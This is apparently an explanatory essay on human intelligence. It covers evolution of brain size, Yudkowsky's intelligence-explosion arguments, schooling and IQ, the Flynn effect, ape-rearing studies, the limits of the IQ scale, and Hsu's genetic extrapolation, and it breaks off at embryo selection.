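*On possible discontinuities between human and nonhuman minds* (Wasserman, 2008) suggests a way to test the role of experience in relational thought. Psychologists don't yet know which early experiences lead children to think relationally. If they found out, they could give young animals the same experiences and see whether the animals develop relational thought too.

The accounts may also be partly compatible. Cantlon and Piantadosi think an increasingly demanding culture may have favoured people with more capacity, so culture could explain why evolution increased it. None of these explanations is based on the correlations behind g. Cantlon and Piantadosi make no claim about differences among people, and they warn that these may not have the same causes as differences between species.

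### Genes that everyone carries

The genetic causes seem to differ. IQ differences among people come from many tiny genetic effects and from their environments, whereas the gap between humans and chimpanzees comes partly from genetic changes that all humans share.

One candidate is NOTCH2NL, a family of partial copies of an older gene called NOTCH2. According to *Evolution of Human Brain Size-Associated NOTCH2NL Genes Proceeds toward Reduced Protein Levels* (2020), the human versions appeared during the period when the brain tripled in size. *Evolving Roles of Notch Signaling in Cortical Development* describes experiments in which increasing NOTCH2NL activity in mouse embryos or lab-grown human brain tissue kept neuron-producing cells dividing for longer before they turned into neurons. Removing the genes made the cells become neurons sooner and produce fewer of them. People who lack some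 of these genes can have unusually small heads, and people with extra copies can have unusually large ones.

Real, Hebbar and colleagues (2026), in *Genetic diversity and regulatory features of human-specific NOTCH2NL duplications*, examined this region in 70 human genome copies (each person has two) and 12 from other apes. Other apes also have NOTCH2NL-like genes, but Real and colleagues predict that only the human genes make a stable protein, most likely because the human genes lack four letters of DNA. People don't all have the same set of NOTCH2NL genes. NOTCH2NLA was in every human copy, but NOTCH2NLB was in only about two thirds, and a few lacked NOTCH2NLC.

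A study of why people differ in IQ can't detect the effect of having NOTCH2NLA if nobody lacks it, just as heritability can't show that genes give people two legs. Such studies have also usually left out this part of the genome, because standard sequencing can't tell the nearly identical copies there apart. NOTCH2NL probably contributed to the growth of the human brain, but how much is unknown.

### A chimpanzee's IQ, calculated from brain size

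Brain volume varies both among people and between species, which makes it a possible common scale for the two. *Of differing methods, disputed estimates and discordant interpretations* (Pietschnig, Gerdesmann and colleagues, 2022) combined studies of more than 26,000 people and found a correlation of 0.24 between brain volume and IQ. The estimate ranged from 0.10 to 0.37 depending on the choice of method. *Genetic variation, brain, and intelligence differences* reports a similar correlation of 0.276 in a single sample of 18,426 people from UK Biobank.

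Suppose the average human brain has a volume of 1,350 cubic centimeters, with a standard deviation of 120, and a chimpanzee's has 390. These are round figures. The chimpanzee's brain is then (1,350 − 390) / 120 = 8 standard deviations below the human average. The trend line among people predicts that IQ falls by 0.24 standard deviations for each standard deviation of brain volume:

predicted IQ = 100 − 0.24 × 8 × 15 ≈ 71

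Herrmann and colleagues say that human brains are roughly three times as large as those of great apes, while Yudkowsky says they are about four times as large as a chimpanzee's. The table shows how much the estimate depends on the inputs.

| Correlation | Chimpanzee brain one third of human size | 390 cubic centimeters | One quarter of human size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 89 | 88 | 87 |
| 0.24 | 73 | 71 | 70 |
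| 0.37 | 58 | 56 | 53 |

All these answers are absurd. Nearly 3 percent of people have an IQ below 71, and most people with a score of 71 can hold a conversation, cook a meal and work, but a chimpanzee couldn't understand the instructions for the test. A better estimate of the correlation wouldn't help, because even a perfect correlation would give a meaningless IQ of −20. For an elephant, whose brain is about three and a half times as large as a human's, the original formula predicts an IQ of about 200.

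The trend line fails because it estimates how IQ varies with brain volume among people, whose basic wiring, length of childhood and ability to learn a language are nearly constant. All of these differ at once between humans and chimpanzees. Nobody in the data has a brain volume anywhere near eight standard deviations below average, so there is also no evidence that the line stays straight that far out. Even among people, the correlation doesn't show that volume itself raises IQ, because something else, such as good childhood nutrition, could increase both.

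Brain volume and IQ have a correlation of 0.24 among people, so brain volume predicts only about 6 percent of the variance in IQ. The tripling of brain size could still have been important in human evolution.

### What did evolution gain from larger brains?

Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, uses human evolution to ask whether improving a mind gets steadily harder. He is interested in the statistician I. J. Good's 1965 idea that a machine better than people at designing machines could design a better one, which could design a better one still. Whether this process accelerates or dies out depends on how much each improvement helps with the next.

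Yudkowsky accepts that we can infer little from brain size alone. Organs can change size quickly when natural selection favours it, so he thinks humans would have evolved much sooner if a larger ape brain had been enough. He concludes that most of the difference must be in how the brain works, which he calls its algorithms. But growth in size can still show whether the benefits of larger brains outweighed their drawbacks.

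The human brain uses about 20 percent of the body's energy. Suppose a mutation lets it do the same work with 19 percent. If more thinking would bring little benefit, evolution should favor using less energy, and the brain should shrink. But the brains of human ancestors grew over millions of years. Yudkowsky concludes that better algorithms made additional brain tissue more valuable, just as more efficient lamps can lead people to buy so much more light that they spend more on it in total. He also concludes that human intelligence required only a fourfold increase in brain size, not a hundredfold one.

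He also argues from how long the steps in human evolution took. He puts about 3.2 million years between the early ancestor *Australopithecus* and *Homo erectus*, and 1.8 million between *Homo erectus* and modern humans. If each improvement had been much harder than the last, the later step should have taken far longer. He admits that the choice of these fossils is arbitrary and that selection for intelligence may have become stronger over time.

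Yudkowsky therefore adds a calculation from population genetics. A mutation that increases its carrier's expected number of offspring by a fraction *s* has a probability of about 2*s* of spreading to everyone. In a population of *N*, this takes about 2 ln(*N*)/*s* generations. With *N* = 10,000 and an advantage of 1 percent, the probability is 2 percent and the time is about 1,800 generations, or 46,000 years if a generation lasts 25 years. With an advantage of 0.1 percent, the probability falls to 0.2 percent and the time rises to 460,000 years. Yudkowsky argues that the evolution of intelligence would have nearly stopped if the advantage of each new mutation had kept shrinking.

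But the calculation concerns the number of offspring, which may not match gains in intelligence. As Yudkowsky acknowledges, if people preferred the cleverest available mate, a tiny improvement in intelligence could lead to many more offspring. Other causes could also have made brains grow. A richer diet would make it easier to meet the brain's energy needs, and a growing stock of knowledge would make a larger brain more useful. There is good evidence that large gains in human ability did not require enormous brains, but weaker evidence that better algorithms produced them.

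### Was culture a one-time gain?

Yudkowsky discusses at length the objection that the Moon landing is a poor measure of the difference between one human brain and one chimpanzee brain. Humans are much more numerous than chimpanzees and can pass on what they know. The more of human success we attribute to shared knowledge, the less we can attribute to better brains. If the great advance came from starting to accumulate knowledge, a species can make it only once, and a mind as far above ours as ours is above a chimpanzee's might gain much less.

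A similar argument applies to abstraction. Humans can understand the number 37 and, with effort, linear algebra. In Greg Egan's novel *Schild's Ladder*, any mind that reaches the human level can think about anything thinkable, so there is no higher level of generality.

Yudkowsky finds the argument about abstraction weaker, because some people probably can't learn linear algebra at all. If humans have passed a threshold, many are barely over it. He replies to the argument about culture that people still share knowledge very inefficiently. They spend years in school learning what others already know, whereas machines might copy a complete skill from one to another. The printing press brought large gains long after speech and writing, which would be surprising if nearly all the benefit came from the first step.

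He also gives the other side's answer, that going from no accumulation to a little may matter more than all later improvements. Whether it does depends on how knowledge grows. Suppose each generation makes one discovery and passes on a fraction *p* of everything it knows. The stock of knowledge then levels off at 1/(1 − *p*) discoveries, which is 1 if nothing survives, 2 if half survives, 10 if 90 percent survives and 100 if 99 percent survives. In this model, most of the benefit comes from the last improvements in passing knowledge on. But if there were only a limited number of useful things to discover, the early improvements could matter most.

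The manioc example and the toddlers' large lead in learning from a demonstration both support the claim that culture explains much of the gap. But learning from others is something an individual brain does, and Yudkowsky argues that chimpanzees would never understand linear algebra even if they could transfer skills directly from brain to brain. If accumulated knowledge and the ability to learn it are both necessary, we can't say how much of the gap belongs to each, just as we can't say how much of a rectangle's area comes from its width. Yudkowsky thinks it unlikely that humans have already passed every important threshold, but all the most impressive evidence comes from a single species, and he concedes that records of past growth can hardly confirm or refute a one-time gain.

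## What does schooling change, and does it raise g?

If human success depends on both accumulated knowledge and the ability to learn it, schools are a good place to study how the two combine, because researchers can count the years of schooling children get. An extra year of school raises IQ scores by about 1 to 5 points. Most of the gain seems to come from better specific skills rather than a higher g. The few apes that grew up with human teaching learned more than other apes but fell far behind human children.

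### How well do tests predict exam results?

Deary, Strand and colleagues (2007), in *Intelligence and educational achievement*, followed more than 70,000 English children from mental tests at age 11 to national examinations at 16. They extracted g from the tests and a general factor from the examination results. The two correlated at 0.81, so g at 11 accounted for about 66 percent (0.81 squared) of the variance in general exam performance. In individual subjects, it accounted for 58.6 percent of the variance in mathematics, 48 percent in English and 18.1 percent in art and design.

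At the time, an important standard for sixteen-year-olds in England was five or more grades of C or above. Of the children with average g, 58 percent met it, compared with 91 percent of those one standard deviation above the average and 16 percent of those one standard deviation below.

The correlation of 0.81 is unusually high because each factor combines many measurements, which reduces the effect of chance on any one test. Lövdén, Fratiglioni and colleagues (2020), in *Education and Cognitive Functioning Across the Life Span*, report correlations of 0.4 to 0.7 between general ability and school achievement. Even a correlation as high as 0.81 doesn't show how much children learn at school, because correlations don't depend on average scores.

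### Three ways to measure the effect of a year of school

People with more education have higher IQs, but children with higher IQs also stay in education longer. To separate the two effects, *How much does education improve intelligence?* (Ritchie and Tucker-Drob, 2018) combined 42 data sets, covering more than 600,000 people, from studies that used one of three designs.

| Design | Data sets | People | Average age at the later test | IQ points per extra year |
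|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control for earlier IQ | 10 | 51,645 | 63 | 1.2 |
| Changes in school-leaving law | 12 | 456,963 | 48 | 2.1 |
| Age cutoffs for starting school | 20 | 107,204 | 10 | 5.2 |

Studies that control for earlier IQ compare people who had similar scores as children but spent different amounts of time in education. This design covers every level of education, but it doesn't explain why some people stayed longer. Childhood scores also contain measurement error. If two children both score 110 and one stays at school longer, that child was probably abler to begin with, and a later test may show the difference even if the extra schooling had no effect.

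Suppose schooling has no effect, the childhood test has a reliability of 0.9, and true ability correlates at 0.45 with years of schooling, which have a standard deviation of 2.5 years. The method would still show a gain of about 0.3 points per year, a quarter of the published estimate.

Reforms that lengthen compulsory schooling avoid much of this problem, because they keep children at school whatever their ability. Norway raised compulsory schooling from seven years to nine between 1955 and 1972, with different areas changing at different times. Brinch and Galloway estimated from young men's scores on a military test that each extra year added 3.7 points. Some boys would have stayed at school anyway, so researchers divide the difference in scores by the difference in schooling. If a reform adds 0.2 years to the average boy's schooling and 0.6 points to the average score, the estimate for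 a full year is 0.6/0.2 = 3 points. The calculation assumes that the reform affected scores only through schooling. The result applies only to children who would otherwise have left, so it doesn't tell us the effect of a year at university.

Researchers can also separate the effects of schooling and age by using the cutoff date for starting school. A child born just before the cutoff may be only days older than one born just after it, yet has had an extra year of school. In Israel, Cahan and Cohen tested over 12,000 children aged about 10 to 12 and found that school improved scores on all twelve tests. A year of school had about twice the effect of a year of age. Few children have birthdays right next to the cutoff, so researchers plot how scores rise with age within each grade, extend the lines to the cutoff and measure the gap between them. This assumes that the same trends continue up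 to the cutoff, which is hard to check.

Cutoff studies test children who are still at school, and Ritchie and Tucker-Drob found none that followed the children into adulthood. Many of the tests cover what schools teach directly, such as reading and arithmetic. The estimated gain was 6.2 points on those tests and 3.8 on the others.

The best evidence for lasting effects comes from the changes in law. They suggest a gain of about 2 IQ points per year of schooling, or 1.4 after a correction for the chance that journals published mainly the larger effects. Later years may add less than earlier ones, and Ritchie and Tucker-Drob knew of no rigorous study that had tested this, so we can't multiply 2 points by twelve years and conclude that someone who never went to school would score 24 points lower.

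Comparisons within families offer some evidence that schooling improves reasoning. Columbia University Mailman School of Public Health's *Sibling Study Finds Early Education Boosts Brain Power* describes research on adult siblings in Indonesia, in which the first nine years of schooling had the largest effects on reasoning. Among the children of less-educated mothers, the benefit shrank at higher levels of education. The researchers checked their method with height, which schooling shouldn't affect. More-educated people were taller on average, but they were no taller than their less-educated siblings. However, this check can't rule out that parents kept the brighter child in school longer.

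Identical twins have the same genes, so genetic differences can't explain why their scores differ. PsyPost's *Major IQ differences in identical twins linked to schooling* reports on a 2025 study that linked IQ differences between identical twins raised apart to differences in their education. Here too, the twin who was already doing better may have stayed in school longer.

### Does the gain pass through g?

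An IQ score combines several tests, so it can rise without a rise in g. The earlier example had tests of vocabulary, arithmetic and memory for digits, with loadings of 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6. Suppose an IQ score is based on their sum. A year of school might raise g by 0.14 standard deviations, which would improve each test in proportion to its loading, or it might just teach children more words. The table gives the gain on each test in standard deviations.

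| | Vocabulary | Arithmetic | Memory for digits | Gain in IQ points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School raises g | 0.11 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 1.8 |
| School teaches only words | 0.30 | 0 | 0 | 1.8 |

The gain in IQ is the same in both cases, so researchers have to look at the separate tests. Ritchie, Bates and Deary (2015), in *Is Education Associated With Improvements in General Cognitive Ability*, did this with 1,091 people born in 1936, most of whom had taken an intelligence test in a Scottish national survey at age 11. At about 70 they took ten tests of memory, reasoning, speed and other abilities. The researchers compared three models, all of which took IQ at 11 into account:

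- Schooling raises g, which improves all the tests.
- Schooling raises g and also improves some tests directly.
- Schooling improves some tests directly and has no effect on g.

The model in which schooling had no effect on g fitted the data best. In this model, schooling improved scores on seven of the ten tests, including one of abstract reasoning. The largest effect was on memory for stories, where an extra year of schooling raised scores by about 2 points on the IQ scale. Schooling had no clear direct effect on three tests of working memory, such as repeating digits backwards. Those tests correlated with all the others, so a higher g should have raised scores on them too.

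The statistical evidence is weaker than this ranking suggests. The researchers compared the models using AIC, a score based on fit and complexity, where lower is better. The model with no effect on g scored 19 points lower than the g-only model and 10 lower than the mixed model. But all three models fitted the data well, and when the researchers adjusted each later test separately for IQ at 11, the lead over the mixed model fell to less than 2 points. They also had only one childhood test, taken almost sixty years before the later ones, so schooling might have raised g at 20 and the effect might have disappeared by 70.

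Lövdén and colleagues reviewed the research five years later and found that studies of this question generally point to gains in narrower skills rather than in g. But the gains aren't limited to what teachers teach directly. In the studies of changes in the law, an extra year of schooling raised scores by 2.3 points on tests of reasoning, memory and speed and by 1.0 on tests of knowledge, though the difference between the two gains could be due to chance. *Education Is Positively and Causally Linked With Spatial Navigation Ability* also used changes in school-leaving age, and found that more schooling made people better at finding their way, a skill few schools teach. Pupils may learn strategies at school that they can use on many kinds of task.

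How to interpret these results depends on whether g is a cause of test scores or an index. If it is a cause, schooling seems to leave it mostly unchanged. Lövdén and colleagues point out that if g arises because abilities help one another grow, education could never act on g directly, only on the abilities. Even then, some of the benefit should spread to other abilities. In the mutualism simulation with 16 abilities, raising the ceiling of one ability by 1 would eventually raise that ability by 1.14 and each of the others by 0.19. Gains that never reach certain tests are therefore hard to explain under mutualism too, at least if abilities help one another that strongly.

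### Does an extra year change the brain?

In 1972 Britain raised the school-leaving age from 15 to 16 for people born from September 1957. Judd and Kievit (2025), in *No effect of additional education on long-term brain structure*, used brain scans from UK Biobank to compare people born on either side of that date. They found no difference in the surface area or thickness of the cortex, in total brain volume, or in the connections between regions. They also found no differences when they tested many smaller regions.

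They regard this as strong evidence that an extra year has no lasting effect on brain structure that these scans can detect. The evidence is weaker than it seems, because they estimate that only about 10 percent of the people in their sample stayed at school because of the law, and the rest would have stayed anyway. If the extra year had changed some brain measure by 0.2 standard deviations in those it affected, the average difference between the two groups would be only 0.02 standard deviations. The main comparisons used about 5,000 people, too few to detect such a small difference reliably. The study makes large changes in brain structure unlikely, but modest ones remain possible.

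### Why do early gains fade?

Programmes for very young children often produce large gains in test scores, but these tend to shrink once the programme ends. Lövdén and colleagues report that they shrink fastest in the first few years. The gains from ordinary schooling seem to last longer. In the studies of changes in the law, the effect was no smaller at age 71 than at 18. In the studies that control for earlier IQ, it was still 0.5 points per year of schooling at 83, down from 2.2 at 18.

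One possible reason is that longer schooling changes what people do afterwards. Ritchie and Tucker-Drob suggest it may lead to more complex work, which keeps skills in use. A preschool programme ends just before all children start school, where those who did not attend it can learn much of the same material. Lövdén and colleagues think some of the gain from ordinary schooling may also fade. This could explain why children still in school gain about 5 points from an extra year, while adults keep only about 2.

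A programme's effect on IQ can fade even if children remember everything they learned, because IQ compares them with others of their age, who may catch up. Suppose a preschool programme teaches children 500 words that their classmates learn two years later. At age eight the two groups have the same vocabulary and the programme's effect on IQ is zero, although no child has forgotten any of the words. The mutualism model also predicts this pattern, because in that model a head start doesn't affect the final level of an ability. A programme would have a lasting effect only if it raised the ceilings of abilities or strengthened the links between them.

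### Why did scores rise for decades?

IQ scores rose throughout the twentieth century, typically by 2 to 4 points per decade, according to *Inconsistent Flynn effect patterns may be due to a decreasing positive manifold*. Psychologists call this the Flynn effect, after the researcher James Flynn. Test-takers don't notice it because publishers reset the average to 100 in each new edition. At 3 points per decade, an average person from a century ago would score only 70 by today's standards, low enough that people are often assessed for intellectual disability. Yet average people then ran farms and shops, raised families and repaired machines, so the scores can't mean the same thing in both periods.

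Genes can't have changed enough in so short a time to explain the rise. *Flynn effect and its reversal are both environmentally caused* (2018) reports that the military test scores of Norwegian men born between 1962 and 1991 rose and later fell even within families. Brothers have the same parents, so a change in which families have more children can't explain the trend. Longer schooling is one likely cause of the rise, as Ritchie, Bates and Deary suggest.

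To find out whether g rose, researchers first have to check that the tests still measure it in the same way. For each test they can write:

average score = baseline + loading × average g

Measurement invariance requires every baseline and loading to stay the same from one generation to the next. If average g then rises by half a standard deviation, our three tests should improve by 0.40, 0.35 and 0.30. Suppose they instead improve by 0.10, 0.20 and 0.90. A rise in g alone can't produce that pattern, so the baseline of the memory test must have changed. People with the same g now score higher on it than before, perhaps because they practise such tasks more often.

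In *Are intelligence tests measurement invariant over time?*, Wicherts, Dolan and colleagues (2004) tested for measurement invariance in five data sets, including Dutch results on the Wechsler adult scale from 1967 and 1999. Invariance failed in all five, though only some of the subtests were biased. We therefore can't treat the rise in scores as an equal rise in g, but we can't rule out that g rose somewhat.

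Norway is a particularly clear case because its armed forces have given young men the same test every year since 1954. The test consists of figure puzzles, word similarities and mathematical problems. In *Reevaluating the Flynn effect, and the reversal*, Nordmo, Norrøne and Lang-Ree (2025) found that the rise in scores did not reflect a uniform rise in the general factor. They also attribute the later decline, which came mainly from the word and number tests, to specific abilities. A word that was common in 1954 may be rare today, so even an unchanged test can become harder.

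The strength of g can also change over time, and it may move in the opposite direction from test scores. *Inconsistent Flynn effect patterns* compared samples of German speakers from 2005 and 2024, 1,267 people in all. Scores rose on all six subtests, but they became less closely correlated, so the general factor accounted for less of the variance.

Other studies don't show the same connection. Oberleiter, Wurzer and colleagues (2025), in *Generational IQ test score changes and the positive manifold of intelligence*, found score gains among Austrian air force pilots and air traffic controllers without a meaningful change in the strength of the correlations between tests. Andrzejewski, Fries and Pietschnig (2026), in *Executive Function Flynn Effects Are Independent of Psychometric g in Aging Populations*, found that changes in older Europeans' scores were unrelated to changes in the strength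 of these correlations. Pilots are highly selected and older people may differ from the young, so it is too early to say whether g is weakening in general.

### What happens when an ape gets a human childhood?

In 1931 the American psychologist Winthrop Kellogg and his wife Luella took a seven-month-old chimpanzee named Gua into their home. For nine months they raised her with their son Donald, who was ten months old when she arrived, and treated the two as much alike as they could. As they describe in *The Ape and the Child* (1933), Gua was ahead at first, and was quicker to use a spoon and obey simple spoken requests. Donald began to imitate her food bark, but he overtook her in understanding speech, and she never learned to say a word.

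Gua's failure to speak isn't good evidence about her intelligence, because chimpanzees have little control over their voices. A keyboard of symbols avoids this problem. Kanzi, a bonobo, picked up the symbols as an infant while researchers were trying to teach them to his adoptive mother. His keyboard utterances stayed at little more than one unit of meaning, but he understood much longer sentences. When he was eight, Sue Savage-Rumbaugh and her colleagues gave him 660 unfamiliar spoken instructions, such as requests to put one object in another. He carried out 72 percent of them correctly, compared with 66 percent for a two-year-old girl.

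Kanzi's upbringing clearly made a great difference, since no wild bonobo learns to follow English sentences, but it did not give him a human child's ability to learn language. The girl was six years younger and already used longer utterances than he did. A few apes can't establish the limit for a whole species, and a better teaching method might achieve more. But ordinary children go far beyond what Kanzi learned without any special method.

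The cutoff studies compare similar children on either side of a cutoff date whose teaching differs, so the difference in their scores shows the effect of teaching. The Kelloggs gave a child and an ape similar teaching at home, so the difference in results mostly reflects the difference between the learners. Schooling moves people within the range that their species-typical capacity allows, but the same teaching doesn't bring an ape into that range.

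### Separating the ability to learn from what a learner knows

A test score depends both on how well someone learns and on what they have had the chance to learn. In the simplest model,

knowledge = speed of learning × time spent learning

A vocabulary test can't distinguish someone who learned ten words an hour for 100 hours from someone who learned five an hour for 200 hours, because both know 1,000 words.

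Among people with similar schooling, a vocabulary test can still be a good guide to how fast they learn. If vocabulary is the product of learning speed and learning time, its logarithm is the sum of their logarithms, and the variances add if the two are independent. Suppose the standard deviation is 0.3 for the logarithm of speed and 0.1 for the logarithm of time. Differences in speed then account for 0.09/(0.09 + 0.01), or 90 percent, of the variance in the logarithm of vocabulary. If people's opportunities vary much more, so that the standard deviation for time is 0.6, the share falls to 0.09/(0.09 + 0.36), or 20 percent. This may help explain why vocabulary can have a high loading on g within one country and generation, yet be a poor way to compare people who grew up a century apart, or to compare a person to a language model trained on more text than anyone could read.

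Psychologists try to reduce the problem with puzzles that need little knowledge, but schooling improves scores on those as well. A better method is to teach two learners something new for the same length of time and measure how much each improves. Researchers did roughly this when they taught chimpanzees and six-year-olds to find the odd one out among three objects, which the children learned far faster. Earlier learning still affects the results, though. Someone who already knows Spanish will learn Italian faster than an equally able person who doesn't, and a six-year-old has usually had years of practice at games with rules.

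## Can the IQ scale be extended far beyond the human range?

An IQ score shows how rare someone's performance is among people of the same age, so the scale can't be extended meaningfully far beyond the human range. Only about one person alive should have an IQ of 195 or more, and a score of 1,000 has no defined meaning. Human ability might still rise well above the highest level so far. The physicist Stephen Hsu argues that a person with every favourable gene variant would be about 100 standard deviations above average. Breeding experiments suggest that large gains are possible, but his figure assumes that a trend continues far beyond anyone researchers have tested.

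### Where the scale runs out

Test publishers fit scores to a bell curve, so we can work out how many people should reach each score.

| IQ | Standard deviations above the mean | People who should reach it |
|---|---|---|
| 130 | 2 | one in 44 |
| 160 | 4 | one in 32,000 |
| 190 | 6 | one in a billion |
| 195 | 6.3 | one in 8 billion, roughly the world's population |
| 220 | 8 | one in 1.6 quadrillion |
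| 1,000 | 60 | one in 10⁷⁸⁴ |

If about 100 billion people have ever lived, the chance that even one of them reached 220 is about one in 16,000.

Real IQ tests stop well within the human range. If a publisher tries out a test on 2,000 people of one age, the top scorer is one in 2,000, which corresponds to an IQ of about 149. Any higher score is a guess about people the publisher never tested. Tests also have a ceiling, because everyone who answers every question correctly gets the same top score, whether they found the questions slightly too easy or trivial.

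The original definition of IQ doesn't help extend the scale either. It divided a child's mental age by their actual age and multiplied by 100, so a ten-year-old who performed like a typical twelve-year-old had an IQ of 120. A ten-year-old with an IQ of 1,000 would perform like a typical hundred-year-old, which is still within the human range.

Equal steps in IQ may not be equal steps in ability. Suppose an average person solves ten problems an hour, and each standard deviation of IQ either adds one more or doubles the number. People rank in the same order either way, so their IQs are the same. But at an IQ of 1,000, adding gives 70 problems an hour and doubling gives more than 10¹⁹. The physicist Lev Landau thought differences at the top of his field were multiplicative, and he ranked theorists on a scale where each class had ten times the impact of the class below.

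### Hsu's extrapolation

Hsu (2014), in *On the genetic architecture of intelligence and other quantitative traits*, approaches the question through genetics. Thousands of genetic variants each raise or lower IQ slightly. Nobody has all the favourable ones, but in principle someone could edit an embryo's DNA to include them.

Suppose that *N* places in the genome affect IQ. Each place has a favourable and an unfavourable variant, which are equally common, and every favourable copy adds the same amount. People have two copies of the genome, so each person has 2*N* chances of getting a favourable variant and gets *N* on average. Each chance is like a coin toss, with a variance of 1/4. The number of favourable variants therefore has a variance of 2*N* × 1/4 = *N*/2 and a standard deviation of √(*N*/2). Someone with all 2*N* has *N* more than average, and in standard deviations this is

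*N* / √(*N*/2) = √(2*N*)

If *N* is 10,000, the maximum is 141 standard deviations of the genetic part of IQ above average. At a heritability of one half, each of these equals √0.5, or 0.71, ordinary standard deviations of IQ. The maximum is then 141 × 0.71 = 100 ordinary standard deviations above average, which would be an IQ of 1,600.

The chance of being born with all 20,000 favourable copies is one in 2²⁰⁰⁰⁰, which is why nobody has been. Hsu estimates that the mathematician John von Neumann, famous for his speed of thought and perfect recall, was about six standard deviations above average. Hsu thinks there could be people as far beyond von Neumann as he was beyond a normal person.

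In an essay for the magazine Nautilus, Hsu described the maximum as an IQ of more than 1,000. The 2016 blog post *Superbrains will not come out of a test tube* objected that he has no idea what such a number means. Hsu had conceded in the essay that IQ may have no meaning at that level. His main claim was that such a person would be more capable than anyone who has ever lived. In a later Nautilus essay, *Don't Worry, Smart Machines Will Take Us With Them*, he suggested that genetically enhanced people would help design smarter machines.

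The figure of 100 depends on the assumption that favourable and unfavourable variants are equally common. Hsu himself thinks that most variants affecting IQ are fairly rare and harmful, as we'd expect if they are part of everyone's mutational load. In his illustration, an average person has 1,000 harmful variants, and every 33 of them lower IQ by one standard deviation, so removing them all would add only 30 standard deviations.

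The maximum also depends on heritability. *The differential effects of common and rare genetic variants on cognitive performance* cites twin studies that put heritability at about 0.6 in adults, but common variants account for only about 0.2. The table shows the maximum under different assumptions, all with 10,000 places in the genome.

| Share of copies that are favourable | Heritability | Standard deviations above average | Nominal IQ |
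|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.5 | 100 | 1,600 |
| 50% | 0.2 | 63 | 1,050 |
| 90% | 0.5 | 33 | 600 |
| 90% | 0.2 | 21 | 420 |

The number of variants is also uncertain. Hsu compared the DNA of several thousand people and found that a difference of one standard deviation in IQ corresponded to about 40 differences in DNA. But random noise in the comparison was larger, at 50 to 100 differences. An error in *N* has a limited effect because the maximum depends on the square root of *N*. With a quarter as many variants, the maximum would be half as high. If some variants have larger effects than others, the maximum is lower still. But even the lowest figure in the table is far above any human who has lived, so the most important objection is to the straight line itself.

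### Does the line stay straight?

Hsu's calculation assumes that the effects of genetic variants add up, so that a favourable variant adds as much to a genius's IQ as to an average person's. He has good evidence that this is roughly true within the human range. Relatives resemble each other in IQ roughly in proportion to the genes they share, and cattle breeders predict milk yields well by adding up the effects of many variants.

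Hsu also gives a theoretical reason why differences between people would look additive, but it counts against extending the line. If harmful variants are rare, few people have any particular pair of them, so differences between people will look additive even if the genes interact strongly. Hsu says his argument allows for such interactions. But someone with every favourable variant would have thousands of rare combinations at once, so the interactions could matter a great deal.

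Suppose that *x* is the number of standard deviations the additive model predicts, and that the true result is

ability = *x* − *x*²/100

On this curve, someone predicted to be 3 standard deviations above average would really be 2.91 above, a difference of little more than one IQ point, which researchers could easily miss. Someone predicted to be 50 above would be 25 above, and someone predicted to be 100 above, who has every favourable variant, would be exactly average. Nobody has evidence for this particular curve, but it is hard to distinguish from a straight line using data from ordinary people. The estimate of a chimpanzee's IQ from its brain volume went wrong because it also extended a human trend too far.

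Researchers also find these variants by comparing people's DNA with their scores on existing tests. A variant that makes people less careless will raise the scores of people who make careless mistakes, but it can't help someone who makes none. Hsu cites a long-term study of gifted children in which higher scores predicted greater achievement even within the top 1 percent. The study's most able group was at the level of one in 10,000, or 3.7 standard deviations above average, and there is no such evidence for the 96 standard deviations beyond that.

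### What maize, chickens and racehorses show

The best evidence for Hsu's view is that breeders have moved plants and animals many standard deviations past their starting populations. In 1896 C. G. Hopkins of the University of Illinois began breeding maize for oil content. He and his successors planted seed from the oiliest ears in one line and the least oily in another, usually keeping about one ear in five. After 61 generations, the two lines were 34 standard deviations apart, according to *From Means to QTL* (Dudley, 2007).

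That gap was 140.6 grams of oil per kilogram, so one standard deviation was about 4.1 grams. After 100 generations, the high line had risen from about 47 grams to 224. It was then (224 − 47)/4.1, or about 43, standard deviations above the original maize, and its oil content was still increasing.

Selective breeding has also changed chickens greatly. In an experiment that began in Virginia in 1957, researchers bred one line for high weight at eight weeks and another for low weight. *Haplotype Purging after Relaxation of Selection in Lines of Chickens* gives the founders' average weights as 878 grams for males and 708 for females. After 40 generations, the high line averaged 1,522 grams and the low line 181, according to *Imputation-Based Fine-Mapping Suggests That Most QTL in an Outbred Chicken Advanced Intercross*. Siegel and Honaker (2025) report in *Sexual dimorphism for juvenile body weight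 in chickens* that the experiment has reached 67 generations.

*Estimation, effectiveness and opportunities of long term genetic improvement*, by the geneticist William Hill, describes a comparison of commercial meat chickens from 2001 with a strain that breeders had kept unchanged since 1957. On the same modern feed, the newer birds weighed 2,903 grams at six weeks, and the older strain weighed 641 grams.

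These results refute the idea that selection must stop near the edge of the original range. But they don't show that existing variants alone can take a trait that far, because new mutations probably supplied part of the gains. The environment also changed. In a sister line bred for protein, nitrogen fertilizer nearly doubled the gain per generation. Each generation of maize and chickens also had to survive and reproduce, which removed the worst combinations of genes. The combination created by making thousands of simultaneous edits to an embryo would not have gone through this filtering.

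Even within the maize experiment, extrapolating the trend lines gave seriously inaccurate predictions in at least nine of twelve cases (Leng, 1961, *Predicted and actual responses during long-term selection for chemical composition in maize*). The low-oil line stopped when it had almost no oil left.

Selection for one trait often damages others. As the maize gained oil, it lost starch. Milk yields of American Holstein cows doubled in about 50 years, and breeding accounted for roughly half of the increase. Over the same period, their fertility fell by about 1 percent a year. Some chickens in the low-weight line won't eat enough. Breeders can correct such problems by selecting for health too, as they have done with chickens' legs, but this leaves less room to select for the original trait.

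Visscher, Gyngell and colleagues (2025), in *Heritable polygenic editing*, expect similar problems in people. Most gene variants affect several traits, and they warn that a very large change in one trait might leave an embryo unable to survive. They think editing even tens or hundreds of the relevant variants could be about 30 years away. They didn't model IQ, but they calculated that editing just five places in the genome could lower LDL cholesterol by about five standard deviations, because rare protective variants have large effects.

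Racehorses are perhaps a better comparison for intelligence than oil in a kernel, since running fast requires many parts of the body to work well together. Hill cites estimates that put the heritability of Thoroughbreds' performance ratings at almost 50 percent, and breeders choose successful horses as sires. Yet winning times in the Kentucky Derby have barely changed since about 1950, and Hill doesn't know why. Cheetahs run faster, so animals in general can exceed that speed, but animals built like horses may not be able to. Trotting horses, however, became about 5 percent faster in 20 years. So a trait can be highly heritable and under strong selection and still hardly improve, and nobody knows whether intelligence would respond to selection more like oil content or like the speed of Thoroughbreds.

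### What can parents gain by choosing an embryo?

Parents who use in vitro fertilization can already choose among embryos by polygenic score, a prediction that adds up the estimated effects of many variants. The average gain depends on how far the best embryo is likely to be ahead and on how much the predictions differ:

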